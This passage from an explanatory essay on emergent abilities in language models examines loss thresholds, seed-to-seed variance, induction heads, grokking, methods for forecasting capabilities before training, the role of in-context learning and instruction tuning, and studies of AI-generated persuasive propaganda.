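Here η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. To connect this with model size, they use a scaling law for models that all train on the same number of tokens:

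L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. An ability that requires a loss below η then appears once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). For example, if L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is 300 million and α is 0.3, the loss is 2.40 at 1 billion parameters, 2.20 at 3 billion and 2.05 at 10 billion. With η at 2.2, the 1-billion-parameter model performs at chance and the 10-billion-parameter model performs better, although the loss falls smoothly as size increases.

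The result is stronger evidence that emergence is unpredictable than that it is sharp. Someone who had only the checkpoints with losses above 2.2 would see no improvement over guessing on any of the three metrics, and so would have no trend to extrapolate. Performance climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2, but this still meets the definition, which requires only a bend in the curve.

The 2.2 figure is also specific to these models. Loss depends on the training text and how developers split it into tokens, so another company's models could have the same ability at a different loss. Du and colleagues found that loss also predicted performance in two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA model. They couldn't check the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never beat guessing on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints.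 Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on later tasks.

### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar answer format

A multiple-choice score can also stay flat because the model hasn't learned the answer format. Suppose a question asks which gas plants absorb, and carbon dioxide is option C. A small model might complete the sentence "Plants absorb carbon" with "dioxide" but not have learned that the expected answer is the letter C. Even a continuous metric won't reveal this knowledge if researchers measure the probabilities of the letters, as is usual on MMLU. The probability of the right letter stays near 25% until the model learns the format.

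*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows that format alone can produce a jump on MMLU. The researchers randomized the weights of the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They then continued its training on news articles and MMLU practice questions mixed in varying proportions, and did this 80 times for each mixture. When practice questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored close to 0%, well below guessing, because they did not give valid answers. When the share was above 20%, every model scored at about the guessing level or higher.

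Two results from Du and colleagues suggest that format doesn't explain their threshold. First, RACE, a reading test, also uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, but performance on it improved from the start. The models could therefore use this kind of format while their loss was still well above 2.2. The researchers think MMLU stayed flat because it is harder. RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of law, history or medicine. Second, GSM8K had the same threshold even though it isn't multiple-choice. This is weaker evidence because they scored GSM8K only by exact match, which can itself produce a flat stretch. Format could still matter in combination with difficulty. A direct test would give the same checkpoints the MMLU questions in a form that doesn't require them to answer with a letter.

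### Training the same small model hundreds of times

At a share of 10%, the 80 models in the Harvard experiment split into a group that stayed near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. The models had the same size and training mixture, and differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training text. Large runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers usually train one model of each size, and each point on a graph of performance against scale then comes from a single seed.

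Zhao and colleagues argue that this practice can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that every training run ends at either 5% or 95% accuracy, and that larger models are more likely to reach 95%. The table shows the average over many runs at each size, and what two laboratories might see if each trained one model per size.

| Relative size | Runs that succeed | Average over all runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
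|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 70% | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability appears at size 8, while Laboratory B would report erratic results. Neither could see that the average rises by 18 points at each step. With these chances of success, about 57% of laboratories would see a single clean jump from 5% to 95%, but they would disagree about the size at which it happens.

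Zhao and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by training small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) from scratch on two tasks. For the first, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For the second, they trained 250 models of each size to count from one number to another over sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60.

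At many model sizes, training runs with different random seeds fell into a low-accuracy and a high-accuracy cluster on the addition task. By choosing different seeds, the researchers could draw a graph with a sudden jump or a nearly straight rise from the same task and training data. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average over all runs rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also grew gradually.

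The one exception was the high cluster itself, which appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers in one series and two attention heads per layer in another. Below that size, no run could add the longer numbers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity the task requires. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Single-layer models failed the counting test at every width, although they counted almost perfectly over the lengths they had trained on. So there was a sudden change with scale, but a graph with one run per size would probably show it at the wrong size.

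The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact match did not create them. On MMLU, the loss also formed more than one cluster, and in a statistical test the probability of a single-peaked distribution producing such a pattern was below one in a thousand. The models' training loss had only one peak, which suggests that the split is specific to the task rather than general noise between runs.

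A third experiment tested whether models learned the grammatical rule for forming English questions. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary produces "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Both rules fitted the training questions but gave different answers on the test questions. With the data mixture that the researchers used to compare model sizes, models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers consistently applied the correct rule and scored 100%, while a few consistently applied the wrong one and scored 0%.

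Random variation between training runs can also make performance seem to get worse with scale. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, and the average fell only because the chance of success dipped. Wei had said that such curves are hard to explain by the choice of metric. A changing chance of success might explain some of them, though nobody has shown this for large models.

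The average can also jump. In the grammar experiment, it rose from near 0% to about 80% when the researchers raised the share of helpful sentences in the training text to 10%. The experiments used either tiny networks or partly rebuilt versions of small ones. Nobody has trained GPT-3 200 times, so we don't know whether its jump in arithmetic would shift or become more gradual with other seeds.

### Sudden changes during a single training run

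A model can also change abruptly during training. GPT-3's arithmetic scores, by contrast, come from finished models of different sizes. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters and another with 10 billion both suddenly learn, early in training, to repeat a name from earlier in a text. A graph of this skill against training steps would show a jump for each model, but a graph against model size would be flat because both finished models have the skill.

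Induction heads are a well-studied example. An attention head is a part of the network that selects earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, suppose a story mentions "Mrs Abernathy" and "Mrs" appears again later. A head in an earlier layer has already added to "Abernathy" the information that "Mrs" came before it. The induction head uses this information to select "Abernathy" and raise its probability, and the same process works for names absent from the training data.

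Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means the model makes better use of earlier text. At every size they studied, models with more than one layer gained most of this ability in a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The change was visible as a bump in the training loss, which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

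When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in a way that changed when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledge, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational. They also do not expect the narrow copying rule alone to explain all in-context learning, and suggest that the same heads perform looser kinds of matching.

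*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines small two-layer transformers that had to label an item by finding its match in the prompt. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98%, which suggests that the second layer's heads produce the answer.

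The timing of a sudden change can be predictable, at least in a simplified setting. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

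Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples that comes long after a network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small networks trained on artificial datasets, such as tables of modular arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). This is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. If a network trains on half of the 144 sums on a 12-hour clock, it soon gets all 72 training sums right but does no better than chance on the other 72, because it has memorised answers without finding the rule. With enough further training, its performance on the unseen sums can rise from chance to perfect. Power and colleagues found that smaller datasets required more training before this happened.

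The delay depends heavily on the setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace it to the overall size of the network's weights. Training loss is low over a wide range of weight sizes, while loss on unseen examples is low only in a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise quickly and generalise much later, once training has shrunk the weights. They used this account to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on the artificial datasets where it had first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delay in linear regression and other simple statistical models, so it requires neither scale nor a neural network.

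It is unclear how far grokking applies to the pre-training of large models, because they see most of their text only once and have little chance to memorise it first. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might have fitted certain patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest of its text.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* provides weaker evidence for a sudden change. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply, but the training loss showed no jump.

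Hong and Hong argue that scoring can't be responsible for the jump, because they used continuous statistics rather than task accuracy. But those statistics depend on counting a word as correct only if every letter is right, so "yo" gets no partial credit for being close to "you". By the p^L argument, a smooth improvement in predicting letters could then produce a fairly abrupt rise in whole words. Their default method of generating text adds another threshold, because it always takes the most probable character. They also date the transition only loosely, describing step 300 as approaching it and step 350 as inside it. The smooth loss is therefore equally compatible with a hidden reorganisation and with ordinary gradual learning.

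### How a jump in time can become a jump across sizes

A jump during training can look like a jump between model sizes if training ends before some models have reached it. Du and colleagues trained several models with 6 billion parameters on at most 250 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on MMLU. Their main model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens and passed the threshold. A laboratory that stopped every model at 250 billion tokens might conclude that the ability requires more than 6 billion parameters, when training on more text would have been enough.

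Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained models on a large body of web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts each model had learned. This number changed abruptly as model size increased and as the share of biographies increased, and the transitions remained when the researchers measured loss, a continuous metric. Below a critical share, models learned almost none of the facts even after seeing each one thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which goes first to the text that reduces a model's loss the most. In both this study and the Harvard addition experiment, an ability appeared abruptly although researchers had deliberately put the relevant material, biographies or sums, in the training text.

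Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang, who analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. These models came from many developers and differed in their training text and methods, so a threshold in loss would fall at a different size for each family, and averaging over them would hide even a sharp change. The study shows that parameter count is a poor guide to when a typical model gains an ability, but it can't show that each family improved smoothly.

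## Attempts to predict an ability before the model is trained

Berti and colleagues point out that, under Wei and colleagues' definition, an emergent ability must also be unpredictable from smaller models. Researchers can test this by using small models to forecast a larger model's score, then comparing the forecast with the actual score. An accurate forecast shows that the ability was predictable, even if it appeared sharply. A failed forecast is weaker evidence that the ability was unpredictable, because a better method might have worked.

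### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while developing GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also used models trained with at most one thousandth of that compute to predict how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs. This ability was measured with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems on which a program counts as correct only if it passes a series of automatic checks. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

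OpenAI did not extrapolate the share of problems solved. A model can attempt the same problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these logarithms and fitted a power law in the training compute C:

−(average log pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

The logarithm turns a steep rise in probability into a smooth fall, as in the argument about exact match. For example, a small model might have a left-hand side of 4.6, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1%. If that value shrinks by 40% with each tenfold increase in compute, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute would have values of 2.8, 1.7 and 1.0, and typical pass rates of 6%, 19% and 37%.

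If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as good for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

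This success was with abilities that small models already have to a slight degree. It gives little evidence about whether we can predict when larger models will solve problems that small models never solve, which matter most to the claim that abilities emerge unpredictably. The forecasts of persuasiveness discussed later also start from models that already persuade people a little. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

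Forecasts can cover more problems if small models try each one many more times, because this makes very low pass rates measurable. PassUntil, one of the forecasting methods in the survey by Berti and colleagues, uses this kind of repeated sampling.

### Fine-tuning small models to locate the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model does no better than chance. They found that a small model trained on a task can begin to succeed at it when only a larger model would succeed from a prompt. Their method uses this in four steps:

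1. Take checkpoints of a small model from different points in its pre-training. All of them should perform at chance when they get only a prompt with a few solved examples.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on the task several times, using a different number of training examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, plot the score against pre-training loss, as Du and colleagues did, and find the threshold below which it starts to rise. With more examples, the threshold moves to a higher loss, so weaker models succeed.
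4. Fit a formula to this movement and extrapolate it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which models without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

They fit two equations together:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

Here L is the pre-training loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E(D) is the threshold. B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and k, α and c are constants that determine how the threshold changes with D.

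For example, suppose a model fine-tuned on 6,400 examples begins to succeed at a loss of 2.30, one fine-tuned on 800 at 2.15, and one fine-tuned on 100 at 2.00. Each eightfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.15, which fits the second equation with α equal to 1. For a prompt with five examples, the same equation gives a threshold of about 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.90 could predict that the ability is absent now but will appear once the loss falls by 0.12.

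Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the smallest model and used the other two to find the true thresholds. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and the forecasts for all four benchmarks were. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to beat chance had used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced checkpoint needed for a successful forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

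This extrapolates much less far than OpenAI's factor of 1,000, as Snell and colleagues note, but the problem is harder. Loss also falls slowly with scale, so a margin of 0.1 in loss covers a wide range of model sizes. They also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to a model with roughly 325 billion parameters and a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model. If a gap of 0.15 corresponds to a model more than four times larger, an error of 0.1 could misplace the threshold by a factor of two or three in size. Most of their errors on the four benchmarks were smaller than 0.1.

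The four successful forecasts were also retrospective, since the larger OpenLLaMA models already existed. Snell and colleagues compared different versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks they used to demonstrate its accuracy, so its errors might be larger on a new task. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although another based on weaker checkpoints had succeeded. However, the method correctly predicted that a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would begin to succeed on MMLU earlier than the first.

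The researchers don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that larger models undergo anyway, or bring out an ability the small model already has. They expect the method to work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

### Predicting one ability from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made forecasts without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few factors can summarise most of the differences between them. Ruan and colleagues extracted these factors with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary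 most between models. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly general ability and accounted for nearly 80%. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

Within each family, the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the three factors to accuracy on a new task:

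accuracy ≈ σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three factors, and the weights and b are constants fitted for each task. If the sum in the brackets is −4, −2, 0 and 2 for four models, their accuracies are 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. A laboratory that had only the first and last models would see a sudden jump from 2% to 88%.

Ruan and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. None of the weaker models had used more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). The test covered four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that amount, because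 many models under the original limit already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate the factors, since it tests arithmetic too.

The curves predicted the rise on all four tasks, often from models that scored only slightly better than chance. They were much more accurate than curves based on training compute or model size. When the researchers varied the cutoff between weak and strong models, the three factors gave a lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups. The forecast was less accurate for converting phonetic symbols, the task on which Wei had noted a large kink in LaMDA's loss. There, the forecast showed roughly where performance would rise but not the shape of the curve.

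Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released over the next four months. The curves remained accurate on the four tasks, even for Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained with more than 400 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. This is good evidence that the researchers had not just tailored their method to models they had already seen.

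But these forecasts used each new model's own scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, so the curve could predict Llama 3.1-405B's score on Persian questions only after the model had been trained and tested on those benchmarks. The method therefore shows that an emergent ability varies predictably with other abilities. To predict it before training, a developer would first have to forecast the benchmark scores from compute, which adds another source of error. The analysis also does not correct for benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training text.

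### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Many of the benchmarks above use multiple-choice questions, and scores on these are hard to forecast even though loss is not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued in 2023 that emergence was largely a result of how models were scored, studied this problem with Schoelkopf and five other researchers in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They concluded that this is because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one.

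Researchers scoring a multiple-choice question discard the probability the model gave to tokens other than the answer options, rescale the options' probabilities to add up to 100%, and then compare them. In a hypothetical example, three models of increasing size answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 10% | 20% | 40% |
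| Probability of Sydney | 6% | 30% | 25% |
| Probability of Melbourne | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Canberra's share of the three | 50% | 36% | 57% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With each larger model, the probability of the right answer, Canberra, doubles and the loss falls by the same amount, so both are easy to extrapolate. But accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned that the answer is probably a large Australian city, which raises Sydney's probability faster than Canberra's. If the large model had given Sydney 45% instead of 25%, it would have answered wrongly with the same loss. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all three options, also gets worse before it improves.

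Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores tracked their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options lowered that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

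This qualifies the 2023 argument. A continuous metric can remove a jump from a graph without making the score easier to forecast, because the information about the wrong options is still missing. The problem doesn't average out over many questions either, because opposite shifts of probability between wrong options need not cancel. Such a shift changes accuracy only when one of the wrong options overtakes the right answer or falls behind it.

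One possible remedy is to forecast the probability a model will assign to each answer option on each question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, and forecasts could use this pattern. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether such forecasts would be accurate.

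### How often the fits hold

Average performance across many tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) fits a curve to the average error over 17 tasks instead of forecasting each one. The models needed to fit this curve still took about ten times as much computing time as those needed to fit the curve for loss.

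Performance on single tasks is less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a straight line against pre-training loss in only 39% of cases, even after a suitable transformation of the scores. The other 61% may still be predictable, since an S-shaped curve can be regular without being straight. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely, so a line that fits under one set-up may not fit under another.

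The results of such checks also depend on how a departure from the trend is defined. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, tested four sizes of CodeGen, a family of coding models, on fixing bugs, translating code and describing changes to a program. They fitted a straight line to the scores and counted an ability as emergent if the scores lay, on average, more than 0.10 from the line on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no emergence. However, in their worked example the four models fixed 0, 0, 0 and 1% of the bugs, so they had almost no bug-fixing ability to predict. The threshold is also so lenient that, with the same four model sizes, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 80% would count as predictable, because they would lie an average of 0.096 from the best line.

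### A steady index and an abrupt benchmark in 2026

The most capable models of 2026 show the same contrast between averages and single tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

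Scores followed a very different pattern on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. It is unrelated to the ARC Challenge science questions. People can solve all of its puzzles, but the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

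An index can rise steadily even if every test in it changes abruptly, just as many small steps can add up to a smooth loss curve. If 20 tests each jumped from 0 to 100%, one a month, their average would rise by 5 percentage points a month. Epoch's index is not a simple average, but combining many tests smooths it in a similar way.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that the ability emerged with scale. The models came from different companies and differed in training data and post-training as well as in size. Developers could also work on this kind of puzzle once the benchmark was public. Scores also depend on the harness. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, a gain of 37 points, with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A test of emergence would need a series of models that differ only in scale, all scored with the same harness.

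## Abilities no one trained for: what prompts and instruction tuning account for

The shape of a performance curve doesn't show whether anyone trained a model for an ability, and neither does a successful forecast. Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined that question in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024) and argued that many abilities credited to scale come instead from the examples in the prompt and from instruction tuning.

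### Taking the examples out of the prompt

In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Even the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has only been pre-trained, answers 12. This requires inferring from the examples that each answer is one more than the true sum.

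GPT-3's arithmetic scores came from prompts with up to 50 solved examples, and many other tests in Wei and colleagues' catalogue also included solved examples. A good score could therefore reflect a general skill at learning from examples in the prompt instead of a separate ability for each task. Instruction tuning creates a second problem because it trains a model on many tasks, some of which may resemble the test.

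Lu and colleagues separated the effects of prompts and instruction tuning by testing base and instruction-tuned models with and without examples in the prompt. The tests covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), according to Berti and colleagues. Base models without examples, which had neither kind of help, did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory for facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar with made-up words. Base models needed examples to work out which of five books is leftmost on a shelf from clues about their order.

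In about 1,000 experiments, Lu and colleagues found that the tasks instruction-tuned models could do without examples overlapped heavily with those base models could do with examples. They concluded that instruction tuning lets a model use an instruction much as a base model uses examples, without adding new reasoning abilities. On this account, in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language explain most of the abilities listed as emergent.

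The overlap is indirect evidence, since easy tasks would be easy by either route even if the routes had nothing in common. A base model that fails without examples may still have the ability, because it may just continue the text with another puzzle instead of answering. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to newer systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which do far better on reasoning tests. But those models had extensive post-training, so their scores aren't evidence of what a base model would do without examples.

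Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested the link between base and instruction-tuned models more directly. They did the instruction tuning themselves, so they knew which tasks each model was tuned on. They produced 90 tuned models and ran most of their experiments on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Across tasks, the scores of tuned models prompted without examples correlated significantly with those of the corresponding base models prompted with examples.

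A rank correlation is weak evidence that the tuned and base models have the same abilities, because it would be perfect even if tuning added 30 points to every score. A more informative comparison used six BIG-Bench tasks outside the tuning data, three of which Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. The tuned models solved no task that the base models couldn't solve when given examples. But six tasks is a small sample, and the researchers did not check whether any test questions had leaked into the pre-training text.

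### Why models learn from examples at all

One could reply to Lu and colleagues that nobody set out to train in-context learning either. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes it as something models do "without being explicitly trained for it". In the paper's experiments, in-context learning depended on the training data. Transformers developed it when items appeared in clusters instead of evenly, and when there were many rare items. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, a surname that occurs in one document in a million may occur forty times in that document. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not develop in-context learning even when trained on such data.

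Explaining GPT-3's ability to add by its ability to learn from examples may therefore only raise the question of why it can learn from examples, and that ability may also appear abruptly. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) reports that in-context learning emerged suddenly in a small controlled experiment as the researchers increased the number of parameters and the amount of data. Lu and colleagues themselves attribute individual jumps in ability to in-context learning improving with scale until it is good enough for a particular task.

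Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows predictably from pre-training, because earlier text helps a model predict later text. Suppose half the documents in a training set spell "colour" the British way and half the American way, and one document uses the word ten times. A model that ignores context gives each spelling a 50% probability, for a total loss of 6.9 on the ten spellings. A model that uses the first spelling to predict the other nine can give the right one a 99% probability each time, for a total loss of 0.8. Pre-training therefore rewards learning from context wherever earlier text is informative. On synthetic data, the paper's theory correctly predicted how the loss falls over the course of a passage.

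Further training can also destroy in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on text in other languages, including Basque. One version, trained on Basque alone, lost nearly all its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps. Another, trained on a mixture with 20% English, kept more than 94% of it. Both versions had the same training loss on Basque text, but only the second improved sharply on multiple-choice tests in Basque. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that many benchmark scores depend on in-context learning.

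Most of their argument holds despite the reply. If a few general skills account for many entries in a catalogue of 137 abilities, those entries are not separate surprises. But their results do not rule out that scale brought something new. Although Olsson and colleagues found a simple form of in-context learning in very small models, it gets stronger in larger ones.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' conclusion about safety is less well supported. They argue that fears of an existential threat are overstated because models only extend patterns from their training data. But if a model can perform a new task after seeing three examples, anyone who supplies the examples can get it to do things its developers never thought to test.

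### Persuasive writing in the training text

Krakauer and colleagues call language models "knowledge-in" systems because their structure comes from the complex material they take in. A quartz crystal, by contrast, gets its electrical properties from simple interactions between atoms. Any explanation of what a language model produces must include what it took in, so "not trained for" can't mean "absent from the training data".

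Persuasion is a clear case. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts GPT-3's training data at more than a trillion words. A collection of web text and books that large includes political speeches, advertisements, debates and online arguments. To predict the next words of a speech against a new airport, a model has to learn what these speeches tend to contain, such as an anecdote about a family under the flight path and an answer to the argument about jobs. A base model that continues the speech convincingly is doing what its developers trained it to do, even if they never thought about persuasion.

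When the training text is public, researchers can look for its influence. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues measured how closely the output probabilities of Pythia, a family of open models, followed the frequency of related phrases in the training text. As the models got larger, the match grew closer on trivia questions but looser on school mathematics and translation, which suggests that the larger models relied less on phrases they had seen for those two tasks. The same method could help show whether a model mostly reuses stock arguments or constructs new ones for an unfamiliar topic.

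### Continuing an argument and changing a reader's mind

Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts text, not on how that text affected readers. If the training data contains two charity appeals, one that raised £2 million and one that raised nothing, the training procedure treats them alike. Some information about success may still get in, since people copy slogans that work and forum users sometimes write that a reply changed their mind, but the loss does not measure belief change. In that respect, persuasion is more plausibly untrained than in-context learning, which lowers the loss directly.

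Imitating persuasive text may nevertheless be enough to persuade people. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 8,221 American adults that compared articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, with articles by GPT-3 davinci. For each of six topics, the researchers gave the model one or two sentences stating the original article's main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

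Among people who read no article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original. The 19.1-percentage-point gap between GPT-3 readers and non-readers is a difference in the share of people who agreed, so it isn't comparable with persuasive effects measured as changes in mean agreement.

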